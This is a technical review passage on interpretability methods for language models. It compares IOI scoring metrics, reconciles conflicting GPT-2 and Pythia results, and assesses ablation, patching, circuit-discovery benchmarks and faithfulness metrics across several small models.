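Top-1 accuracy cannot exceed the preference rate on the same prompts, because whenever the indirect object ranks above every other token, it also ranks above the subject. Chance is 50% for the preference rate, which compares only the two names, and almost zero for top-1 accuracy, which covers the whole vocabulary.

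Xu reported all three scores for three models with about a billion active parameters. OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B come from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 7 billion parameters, arranged in groups called experts, but uses only about 1 billion parameters for any one token.

| Score | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
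| Preference rate | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Logit difference | 4.00 | 3.64 | 3.95 |

OLMoE's top-1 accuracy is about 30 points lower than that of the other two models. But all three have preference rates between 99.6% and 100%, a difference of only two prompts out of 500, and OLMoE even has a larger logit difference than OLMo. Xu explains that punctuation marks or words such as "the" outranked both names on about 41% of OLMoE's prompts, much as other words did for Llama-3.1 8B in Mueller and colleagues' test. The 30-point gap is real, but it is weak evidence of how well OLMoE can tell the giver from the recipient.

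The preference rate is therefore the best of the three for testing whether a model can identify the indirect object. But it quickly reaches its ceiling, as it has here, and then can't rank the models. It also doesn't show whether a model would ever write the name. Top-1 accuracy does show this, but it mixes the ability to choose between names with the tendency to continue with a name at all.

The logit difference has no ceiling and can register small changes, which makes it useful for measuring the effects of interventions. In OLMoE, for example, Xu found that ablating the S-inhibition heads reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95 but left top-1 accuracy almost unchanged. But an average can hide failures. A model with a difference of +9 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half would have the same +4 average as Pythia 1B, but would give the wrong name a higher logit half the time.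 The logit difference also grows when a model becomes more confident in general, even if it makes as many mistakes as before.

### Three results for GPT-2 Small

The conflicting results for GPT-2 Small come from these set-ups:

| | Wang and colleagues | *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* | Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI's GPT-2 Small | OpenAI's GPT-2 Small | "GPT-2 124M" |
| Prompts | 100,000 | 300 | 500 |
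| Templates | 15, in two name orders | 4 | 1, in two name orders |
| Names | 100 | 29 | 42 |
| Preference rate | 99.3% | not reported | 57% |
| Accuracy | not reported | 79.7% (first word) | 13% (top-1) |

The first two results are compatible. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* generated three tokens by greedy decoding and counted an answer as correct only if its first word was the indirect object's name. This is close to top-1 accuracy, which can be far below the preference rate. Wang and colleagues found that the correct name had an average probability of 49%, so another word could often be the most likely.

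The object in the prompt also affected accuracy. Of the 61 failures, 42 came from the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys". On the other 255 prompts, GPT-2 Small was right 92.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues' templates all introduce the object with "a", so "the keys" wouldn't fit into them. The effect held in each of five randomly generated sets, with the model failing on 75 to 93% of the "keys" prompts.

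It is less clear why keys cause trouble. The researchers first suspected interference from an internal feature for cryptographic keys, which was strongly active on these prompts. But when they removed the feature's contribution, accuracy on the 45 prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. A more ordinary explanation is that "the keys to" often precedes "the house" or "the car", so the model may have continued with "the". This is a guess, but measuring the preference rate on the same 45 prompts would test it. A high rate would mean that the model still identified who was receiving the keys.

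Xu's result is harder to reconcile with the others. Xu found a preference rate of 57%, while Wang and colleagues found 99.3%. Both used the same scoring rule, so it can't explain the difference. The prompts are also an unlikely cause, because Xu used the familiar template in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object.

The most likely explanation is that Xu tested a different model. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), a companion paper, lists "GPT-2 124M" as a model trained on the FineWeb-10B web-text dataset with nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's code for training small GPT models. That model has the same architecture as OpenAI's GPT-2 Small but different weights. Xu's IOI paper doesn't say which weights produced its 57%, so this remains an inference. If it is right, that paper's statement that GPT-2 Small "does not solve IOI" is about a different model from the one Wang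 and colleagues studied.

It would also mean that size didn't limit the model, since OpenAI's version has the same number of parameters. The amount of training may have. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that models of different sizes tend to learn tasks fastest after similar amounts of text, and that name-mover heads also emerge at similar points. This model was trained on roughly 10 billion tokens, judging by the dataset's name, and training may have ended before its IOI circuit was complete. It did have some of the circuit's components, since Xu found five working induction heads in it.

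Two other possible causes involve tokenisation. GPT-2's tokeniser attaches a space to the word that follows it, so " Mary" and "Mary" are different tokens. Xu's paper prints the prompt with a space after the final "to". If the code did the same, the tokeniser would turn that space into a separate token, and the model would then have to produce "Mary" without a space, which is unusual in ordinary text. A scorer that looked for " Mary" would almost never find it ranked first. However, Pythia 1B reached 90.4% on what should be the same prompts, so the space may exist only in the printed version. This evidence is not conclusive, because a stray space might harm a smaller model more.

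Tokenization of the names could also have caused errors. Xu checked that each name was a single token for Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE but doesn't mention checking GPT-2's tokenizer. If that tokenizer splits a name in two, the name would be scored on its first fragment. Common first names are rarely split, though, so this could explain a few errors at most. Running OpenAI's weights and the nanoGPT weights on the same 500 prompts would answer most of these questions.

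### Two baselines for Pythia

A similar conflict exists for Pythia. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, measured the logit difference for three Pythia models and three models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family:

| Model | Logit difference | Odds for the right name |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.290 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.408 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.546 | 1.7 to 1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.389 | 1.5 to 1 |
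| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.368 | 3.9 to 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.791 | 2.2 to 1 |

Xu's logit difference of 4.00 for Pythia 1B corresponds to odds of about 55 to 1. Size can't explain this, because Pythia 1B is between two of Venkatesh's models in size, and all the Pythia models trained on the same data.

Venkatesh drew 500 prompts from a public collection of 26 million IOI sentences and kept those in which both names were single tokens. Venkatesh doesn't report whether the names included a leading space. If the code read the logits of "Mary" and "John" without one, it compared two tokens that rarely follow "to", and a small difference between them would be unsurprising. The code may also have treated the wrong name as the correct answer on some sentences, so that positive and negative differences partly cancelled out. Nothing in the paper confirms either explanation.

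There is some independent evidence that the low values come from the set-up rather than the models. Mueller and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5 0.5B ranked the right name above every other token on 99% of IOI prompts. That would be very unlikely if the right name led the subject by only 0.39 on average, unless nearly all the margins were tiny.

Venkatesh treats a positive logit difference as confirmation that all six models can do the task. This criterion is weak because a model can average 0.29 and still make many wrong choices, which would have shown up in the preference rate. The baselines also affect the ablation results, because Venkatesh reports the damage from removing heads as a percentage of the baseline logit difference. With a baseline of 0.29, a change of 0.1 counts as a third of the model's ability, but for Pythia 1B in Xu's set-up it would count as 2.5%.

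### What to hold fixed

A comparison of two models should use exactly the same text for both and record precisely which weights were tested. The researcher then has to check that each name is a single token in both tokenizers when it follows a space. This restriction can exclude useful material. For a task about years, Xu had to drop all dates beginning with 19 because the three tokenizers merge some of the digits in those dates.

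The mix of prompts needs as much care as their wording. Without the "keys" prompts, GPT-2 Small's accuracy in the 300-prompt audit would have been almost 13 points higher. The usual standard error, which treats the 300 prompts as independent, is only 2.3 points and doesn't reflect this effect. Prompts that share an object or a template tend to fail together, much like questions about the same passage in DROP. Even 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates give evidence about only those 15 templates. Two models should therefore be tested on the same objects and templates in the same proportions, and the error bars should treat prompts that share an object or a template as a group.

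Results for ABBA and BABA should appear separately. If one model has a preference rate of 80% in both orders and another has 100% on ABBA and 60% on BABA, their averages are the same, but the second model is biased towards the first name. Explaining the second model's errors requires finding the source of that bias, which would not explain the first model's errors.

Reporting the preference rate and top-1 accuracy together helps identify what needs explaining. If two models differ only in top-1 accuracy, the cause is probably how strongly each predicts a name after "to", and comparing their S-inhibition heads is unlikely to reveal it. If the preference rates differ, the cause may be in the parts that detect the repeated name or copy the other one. Both scores should come from the same run, because a difference between separate runs could be due to the prompts.

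### Other algorithmic tasks

IOI is one of several small tasks that researchers use to isolate a computation. The table gives typical versions:

| Task | Example prompt | Right answer | Computation isolated | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | lamp river … lamp (among random words) | river | Find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it | Loss or accuracy on the repeated token |
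| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | 33 or later | Compare two numbers | Probability or logits of later years minus earlier ones |
| Successor | Monday Tuesday Wednesday Thursday Friday | Saturday | Take the next item in a known order | Top-1 accuracy |
| Key-value retrieval | The secret code is lamp. … What is the secret code? | lamp | Retrieve a value stated earlier | Accuracy, often at several distances |
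| Variable binding | Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in | Paris | Keep two pairs apart | Accuracy or logit difference |
| Entity tracking | The coin is in box A. Tom moves it to box B. The coin is in box | B | Update a stored fact | Accuracy |
| Arithmetic | 47 + 25 = | 72 | Add and carry | Exact match |

Some of these tests are too easy to separate the models. In Xu's version of greater-than, Pythia 1B, OLMo and OLMoE all scored 99.6%. A model could also get every prompt right by always answering "99", because no starting year in the set ends in a number above 88. Comparing the logits of all later years with those of all earlier ones makes this shortcut less effective. On successor sequences, the three models scored between 76.3% and 80.5%, a difference of only five answers out of 118.

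Variable binding separates them more clearly:

| Model | Top-1 accuracy | Preference rate | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 49.0% | 73.2% | 0.39 |
| OLMo 1B | 79.0% | 91.2% | 1.54 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 91.0% | 91.4% | 1.15 |

OLMoE had the lowest top-1 accuracy on IOI but has the highest on this task, so neither task alone measures a general ability to retrieve words from the prompt. OLMoE leads OLMo by 12 points in top-1 accuracy but by very little in preference rate, which suggests that OLMo more often continued with something other than either city. Pythia's lower score is more likely to reflect a capability gap, because it ranked the wrong city above the right one on more than a quarter of the prompts.

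Tasks with the same name can give opposite results. Venkatesh tested induction with a single repeated pair of tokens surrounded by random ones. The loss on each prompt was $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the right token. Pythia-160M's average loss was 7.7 higher than if it had given every token the same probability, and Venkatesh concluded that it had no measurable induction circuit. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) instead repeated whole blocks of random tokens. Pythia-160M predicted the second copy better than the first, and five of its heads showed the attention pattern of induction.

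A repeated block gives the model many signs that the text is repeating, while a repeated pair gives it only one. A loss above the chance level doesn't show that a model lacks induction heads, since a few very confident wrong predictions can raise the average a lot. A smaller model can also beat larger ones on single pairs. In Xu's version, which hides one pair among 256 tokens, the nanoGPT model with 124 million parameters was right 16.1% of the time, compared with 4.05% for Pythia 1B and 1.0% for OLMo 1B. All three have induction heads that matter to this test, so the smaller model's lead isn't evidence that the larger ones lack the mechanism. They may give less weight to one repetition in text that is otherwise random.

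## How are the parts responsible for a task found, and how far can the finding be trusted?

GPT-2 Small's score on IOI doesn't show which of its 144 attention heads are responsible for producing the name, so researchers replace the output of one part at a time and measure how much the score changes. The result depends on what they replace the output with, how they convert the effect into a percentage, and which prompts they use. When two models are compared, each of these choices can produce an apparent difference that doesn't come from the networks themselves.

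### Three ways to remove a part

Let $a(x)$ be a head's output on prompt $x$. In an ablation, the researcher runs the model on $x$ with a substitute in place of $a(x)$:

| Ablation | Substitute | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Nothing |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i a(x_i)$ over $N$ reference prompts | Whatever is constant across the reference prompts |
| Resample | $a(x')$ for one altered prompt $x'$ | Whatever $x'$ has in common with $x$ |

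Mean ablation is less likely than zero ablation to disrupt the later layers with unfamiliar values. But Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that an average can also be unlike anything the model normally produces. Resample ablation avoids this problem by using a vector from a real run. For example, a researcher studying how a model continues "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" can take the substitute from a run on "The key on the cabinet".

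The information that survives ablation affects which heads a researcher finds. In the ABC sentences that Wang and colleagues used for their averages, the next word is still a name, so a head that raises the logits of all names will keep doing so after mean ablation and look unimportant. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if the researcher only wants to know how the model picks the right one. OLMoE's low top-1 accuracy on IOI came from the decision to output a name, so ablating its heads with ABC averages would probably miss the cause.

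### Patching

Activation patching uses two prompts with different right answers and takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the output of every part.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and store the outputs again.
3. Repeat one of the runs, but copy in a single part's output from the other.

Copying from the corrupted run into the clean one is the same as resample ablation, and tests whether the model needs the part. Copying from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether the part is enough to restore the answer. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can supply the name, corrupting one does little damage, but restoring either may bring the answer back.

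When the clean output goes into the corrupted run, researchers usually report the effect as a share of the distance between the two runs:

$$E = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 on the clean prompt, −0.5 on the corrupted one and 2.2 after patching. Then $E = 2.7/4.5 = 0.6$, so patching the part recovers 60% of the effect.

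Percentages account for the different scales of two models' logits, but they are unreliable when a model's clean and corrupted scores are close. Suppose a second model's clean and corrupted scores differ by only 0.3. An error of 0.1 in its patched score then changes the result by 33 percentage points, while the same error in the first model changes it by 2. The measured difference between the clean and corrupted scores is also uncertain. If patching raises the second model's score by 0.15, the reported effect is 50%, but it would be 75% if the true difference were 0.2 and 38% if it were 0.4.

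The weaker model in a pair is more likely to have this problem, because it often separates the two answers less. Venkatesh's percentages for Pythia-160M are unstable for a similar reason. It is safer to report the raw changes with their standard errors, and to add the percentage only when the difference between the clean and corrupted scores is several times its own standard error.

### From the logits back to the names

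A patched head can affect the answer directly or by changing what later heads do. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate these effects. It measures the influence of one sending head on a chosen receiver:

1. Run the model on the IOI sentence and on its ABC version, and store every head's output.
2. Run the IOI sentence again with the sender's output from the ABC version. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, and record what reaches the receiver.
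3. Run the IOI sentence once more, give the receiver the recorded input, and let the rest of the model respond normally.

The researchers first made the logits the receiver. Three heads in the later layers caused a large drop in the logit difference, and the researchers called them name movers. Two others, which they called negative name movers, caused a large increase. They then made the name movers' queries the receiver (a query is the vector that determines what a head attends to). Four earlier heads, the S-inhibition heads, strongly affected these queries. The researchers found the rest of the circuit by continuing backwards through the model.

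Path patching shows where information flows but not what a head does with it. To test whether the name movers copy names, Wang's team calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

### A faster approximation

Patching every connection separately takes one run per connection. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, count 80,581 connections between the parts of Pythia-410M, a fairly small model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which describes how fast the score changes as each part's output changes:

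$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a m$$

Here $a$ is the part's output in the original run and $a'$ is its output on the other prompt. Two forward runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, are enough for every part of the model. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to the connections between parts.

The approximation treats the model as linear, so its estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose a head divides its attention between "Mary" and "John", with a weight of $1/(1+e^{-s})$ on "Mary", and the patch changes $s$ from 4.6 to −4.6. The weight falls by 98 points, from 99% to 1%. But the slope at the starting point is only about 0.01, because the weight is already near its maximum, so the gradient predicts a fall of just 9 points. A researcher who relied on this estimate would wrongly conclude that the patch has little effect.

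EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope at several positions between the two values. In this example, using five evenly spaced positions gives an estimate of 97 points. Mueller and colleagues also used five steps when they tested the method.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers need to test a candidate circuit as a whole, and Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for doing so. Let $F(M)$ be the whole model's average logit difference, $F(C)$ the circuit's when all other parts are ablated, and $C \setminus K$ the circuit without a set of parts $K$.

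| Criterion | Requirement | Formal test |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The circuit does the task as well as the whole model | $F(C) \approx F(M)$ |
| Completeness | It contains every part the model uses for the task | $F(C \setminus K) \approx F(M \setminus K)$ for every $K$ in $C$ |
| Minimality | It contains no irrelevant parts | For each part $v$, there is some $K$ for which removing $v$ as well changes $F(C \setminus K)$ a lot |

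A circuit without the backup name movers could be faithful, since the backups do little while the normal name movers work. But if the researcher ablates the normal name movers in both the circuit and the whole model, the circuit loses most of its ability to output the name, while the model loses only 5% of its logit difference. The completeness test uses this difference to show that the circuit is missing something. The minimality test also uses $K$, because a backup head may matter only after the heads it backs up are removed.

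Checking every subset of 26 heads would take about 67 million tests, so researchers check only some subsets. The published IOI circuit did better than a simpler one that was also faithful, but it failed the hardest tests. Its 87% faithfulness is good evidence that these heads account for most of the model's performance on the task, but not that the list of heads is complete.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

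Mueller and colleagues created the MIB benchmark to compare methods of finding circuits under the same conditions. It covers IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, ARC, and multiple-choice questions whose answers are stated in the question. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The researchers also trained a fifth model to use a known IOI circuit, so that they could check the methods' results against it.

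MIB measures faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated. A method can make its circuits more faithful by making them larger, so MIB tests each method at a range of sizes. If $C_k$ contains a proportion $k$ of the model's connections, the two final scores are

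$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

A high integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) means the method finds parts that help with the task. An integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) near zero means its circuits behave like the full model, including any parts that lower the score. For example, a circuit that leaves out GPT-2 Small's negative name movers can outperform the model, which improves CPR but worsens CMD. CMD is more useful for explaining a gap between two models, because they may differ in the parts that lower the score.

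The table gives some of the CMD results, where lower is better. The last column is for the model with the known circuit. It gives the chance that each method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | ARC (easy), Llama-3.1 8B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
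| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of whole parts | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

EAP-IG with steps between inputs did best on average. Exact patching, which EAP-IG approximates, did much worse on Qwen and was worse than guessing on the known circuit. Mueller's team suggests this is because exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer prompts, and because it measures each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many are missing at once. Even the best method put about a fifth of the pairs in the known circuit's model in the wrong order.

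Later methods have improved some of these scores. In a 2025 competition that used MIB, three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining several methods raised the CPR for IOI in GPT-2 Small from 1.85 to 2.43. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) recalculated the EAP-IG scores on resampled prompts and discarded connections whose effect kept changing sign. Their full method matched or improved on the best CMD in several tests, but scored 0.45 on Llama's multiple-choice questions, where plain EAP had scored 0.09. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a modified gradient method called RelP had the best CMD on three of five Llama tasks and the second best on the other two.

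In MIB's second set of tests, researchers use different methods to find where a model stores an intermediate result. In 17 + 25, for example, the model may store the carried 1. If researchers replace it with the 0 from 30 + 47, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The best method overall, which learns from labelled examples, produced the predicted answer at most 65% of the time for Llama. Features from sparse autoencoders, a popular kind of learned dictionary, were no better than the model's ordinary activations.

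MIB has two limits that matter for explaining capability gaps. Arad and colleagues note that it focuses on models that get at least 75% on a task, so it provides little evidence about how well these methods work on a model that mostly fails. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that MIB's circuit scores test whether a method has found the right parts, but not whether anyone has correctly explained what those parts do.

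### The same circuit, different scores

Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit with small changes to the method. The original 87% came from replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages, except at the token positions where the circuit uses them. When they instead ablated the individual connections outside the circuit, the median score rose well above 100%, although this is a closer test of the proposed circuit. Ablating at all token positions lowered the score. Resample ablation also lowered it, though the drop was not statistically significant when connections were ablated. The score was higher for BABA sentences than for ABBA sentences, and it rose with the number of ABC sentences used to compute the average.

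The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.2, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 0.4. Averaging first gives 1.7/2.1, or 81%, while averaging the two prompts' percentages gives 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. With the other order, a few prompts in Miller's tests had scores of tens of thousands of percent, because the full model gave the names nearly equal logits.

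*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) also reports extreme faithfulness scores of 3.48 for a circuit in Pythia-70M and 0.07 for one in a Gemma model, both for sentences that are briefly ambiguous. The score of 3.48 means that the model preferred one reading much more strongly when everything outside the circuit was removed.

Some of this variation comes from testing different claims. Miller's team examined a tiny transformer that calculates what proportion of the letters so far are x's. One connection carries only the position of each letter. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection has to be in the circuit. Resample ablation leaves it intact, because the positions are the same in both prompts, so the connection can be left out. Both circuits are correct, and the researcher has to decide whether working out the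 position is part of the task. Three automatic methods recovered the circuit perfectly once the reference circuit was defined using the same ablation as theirs.

MIB addresses this by fixing the altered prompts and the scoring rule for everyone. This makes methods comparable, but a different fixed choice could still favour different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the choice of which connections to keep when testing a circuit also has a large effect. Many researchers who find a circuit of connections test it by keeping *every* outgoing connection from the parts involved. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised one circuit's accuracy by 85 points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A circuit can therefore look almost perfect because of connections that are not part of it.

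### Heads that compensate

The backup name movers in GPT-2 Small are an example of what McGrath and colleagues (2023) called the Hydra effect, in which other heads increase their contribution after a researcher ablates an important one. Ablation then underestimates what the head normally does. In a comparison, ablating a head that does the same job in both models may reduce the logit difference by 5% in one and 60% in the other, because the backups compensate more in the first.

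Path patching to the logits avoids much of this problem because it holds the other heads at their original outputs, so they cannot compensate. Researchers can also ablate the suspected head and its backups together. Path patching measures what a head contributes in normal use, while ordinary ablation measures how well the model performs without it.

### Different circuits, same behaviour

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether changing only the prompts would produce a different circuit. The task was to copy a word from a random sequence. The model sees five words followed by a target word, then ten distractors, then the same five words again, and should predict the target. The researchers built prompts from words in four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed control condition. For each condition, they ran the ACDC algorithm three times on fresh prompts. ACDC removes a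 connection whenever doing so changes the model's predictions by less than a set threshold. Across five Pythia models, this produced 75 circuits.

They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. To see whether the differences mattered, they added the connections that appeared in only one condition to those common to all five. If these extra connections did something special for rare words, adding them should have improved accuracy much more on rare words than on common ones.

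| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on other bands as a share of gain on own band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

In the larger models, circuits found for different bands shared few connections, but so did circuits found in repeated runs on the same band. Connections that seemed specific to one band helped the others almost as much. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Most of the apparent specialisation therefore came from the search selecting among connections that could perform the same function.

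A control makes this conclusion more convincing. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and confirmed by ablation that six of them used separate parts for the two rules. In those six, the same procedure found an overlap of 0.79 within a rule and 0.21 between rules, and the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other, so the method can evidently detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct.

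It's less certain that the bands have no specialised parts. Each band's own connections gave it a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points. Bayat Makou's team attributes this to resample ablation, because the advantage disappeared under zero ablation. But zero ablation left the three largest models with almost no ability to copy, so there was little left to measure. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was roughly two to four times as large as under resample ablation, though too variable to be significant. The study also covers only one model family and two tasks. The circuits also transferred well on the second task, subject–verb agreement.

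Sometimes a change in the prompts does reveal a different mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on sums of three numbers also handled sums of two, but the circuit found on sums of two failed on sums of three. Pooling the prompts would have hidden this. Running each circuit on the other's prompts is therefore a better test than counting shared connections. Hanna and colleagues also found that the two measures disagreed, in a study of five models and ten tasks. Circuits for different grammatical tasks overlapped little, yet they performed each other's tasks better than they performed reasoning or factual tasks.

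### A baseline for comparing two models

Suppose a researcher finds one circuit in a base model and one in its fine-tuned version, and their overlap is 0.37. This would suggest that fine-tuning had replaced much of the mechanism. But two runs on Pythia-1.4B, with the same kind of prompts and no fine-tuning, gave almost the same figure. The researcher needs to repeat the search within each model and compare

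$$\Delta = \frac{J_{AA} + J_{BB}}{2} - J_{AB}$$

where $J_{AA}$ and $J_{BB}$ are the average overlaps between repeated runs on the same model, and $J_{AB}$ is the average overlap between the models. If $\Delta$ is near zero, the circuits differ no more between the models than within them.

A permutation test can show whether $\Delta$ is larger than chance would produce. The researcher shuffles the circuits between the two models and checks how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones. Three runs per model are too few, because there are only ten ways to split six circuits into two groups of three, so the smallest possible p-value is 10%. Five runs per model allow 126 splits and a p-value below 1%. Bayat Makou and colleagues also recommend at least five runs for models with a billion parameters or more, based on their own calculation of statistical power.

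Even a real structural difference needs a functional test, such as Xu's comparison with randomly chosen heads or a transplant of activations, heads or layers from one model to the other. For models with different layouts, $\Delta$ can't be computed in this form because their connections don't correspond. Circuit size is a poor substitute. ACDC kept about 4% of the connections in Pythia-410M and 9% in Pythia-1B, but the larger model has far fewer connections in total, so its circuit contained fewer of them.

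Repeating the search takes a lot of computing time. The 75 circuits took about 736 GPU hours, or roughly ten hours each, for models of at most 1.4 billion parameters. EAP-IG is much faster, but on the copying task its circuits recovered only 2 to 15% of the full model's accuracy in the four larger models, compared with 79 to 99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. EAP-IG's good results on MIB don't guarantee that it will find a working circuit for another task, so the researcher should check that its circuits are faithful in both models before comparing them.

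## Do two models that solve the same task use the same mechanism?

Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B all rank the right name above the wrong one on at least 99.6% of IOI prompts. Xu ablated the same kinds of attention head in all three and found that a different ablation did the most damage in each. But Schiffman (2026) studied six other models in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* and concluded that they share a mechanism for the task. Both results can be right, because "the same mechanism" can mean several things.

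In the strictest sense, two models use the same mechanism if each important head in one has a counterpart at the same place in the other. We can't expect separately trained models to meet this standard. When Xu trained one small model from six random seeds, different heads became induction heads each time.

A looser sense of "same mechanism" requires only that both models use the same kinds of head, such as name movers, wherever those heads are in the network. The loosest sense requires only that both models do the same computation, such as finding the repeated name and outputting the other one, whichever kinds of head or other parts they use.

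### Ablating the same kinds of head in three models

Xu chose the heads by their attention patterns. To find name-mover candidates, for example, Xu measured the average attention $a$ from the final "to" to each name and ranked the heads by

$$\frac{a_{\text{IO}}}{\max(a_{\text{S1}},\, a_{\text{S2}})}$$

where IO is the indirect object and S1 and S2 are the two mentions of the subject. S-inhibition candidates had to show the reverse pattern, with at least twice as much attention on the subject. Xu took the top five heads of each of these two kinds, and all the heads above a fixed threshold for previous-token and induction heads. Xu then applied mean ablation to each group.

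As a control, Xu also ablated the same number of other heads, chosen at random from the same layers, and did this with ten random groups for each name-mover and S-inhibition result. The table gives the change in top-1 accuracy in percentage points, with the mean and standard deviation for the random groups in brackets.

| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
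| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| S-inhibition | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |

Ablating OLMo's name movers caused a 17-point drop, but ablating random heads from the same layers as a control caused a drop of almost 10 points, and the difference is less than one standard deviation. The S-inhibition results for Pythia and OLMo are further from their random averages, at 3.9 and 2.7 standard deviations, as is the name-mover result for OLMoE, at 3.4.

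Xu reports these comparisons as ratios, which can mislead when the random average is close to zero. The ratio is 34 for OLMoE's name movers and 7.4 for Pythia's S-inhibition heads, although the two effects are about equally distinguishable from chance. Ten draws can't rule out a true random average of −2 for OLMoE instead of −0.5, which would lower its ratio to 9. A single draw is even less reliable. In Xu's first control for OLMo's S-inhibition heads, the single random group happened to raise accuracy by 5 points, so Xu called the ratio infinite, but the ratio from ten draws was 4.8.

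The largest effect, Pythia's loss of 82 points, has no ten-draw control. The ablated previous-token heads are in layers 1 to 7, so ablating them could disrupt all the later layers. But ablating the same heads left Pythia's accuracy on the greater-than task unchanged, so they are evidently not essential to everything the model does.

### Do the three models really use different kinds of head?

Xu's test may understate how much Pythia relies on its name movers. The same test would probably have made GPT-2 Small's name movers look unimportant, because its backup heads make up for much of their loss. When Xu ablated only Pythia's S-inhibition heads, accuracy fell by 33 points. Ablating both sets of heads together lowered accuracy by 53 points and the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47, so on average the model preferred the wrong name. The name movers therefore contribute, at least when the S-inhibition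 heads are missing.

OLMoE's results depend on the choice of score. In almost all of its top-1 errors, some other word outranks both names. Ablating its name movers may have made this happen more often without making the model prefer the wrong name. The 26-point gain from ablating its previous-token heads must come mostly from other words outranking the names less often, since the model already preferred the right name on 99.6% of prompts. The logit difference is a better measure of the choice between the names, and ablating OLMoE's S-inhibition heads reduced it by about three quarters.

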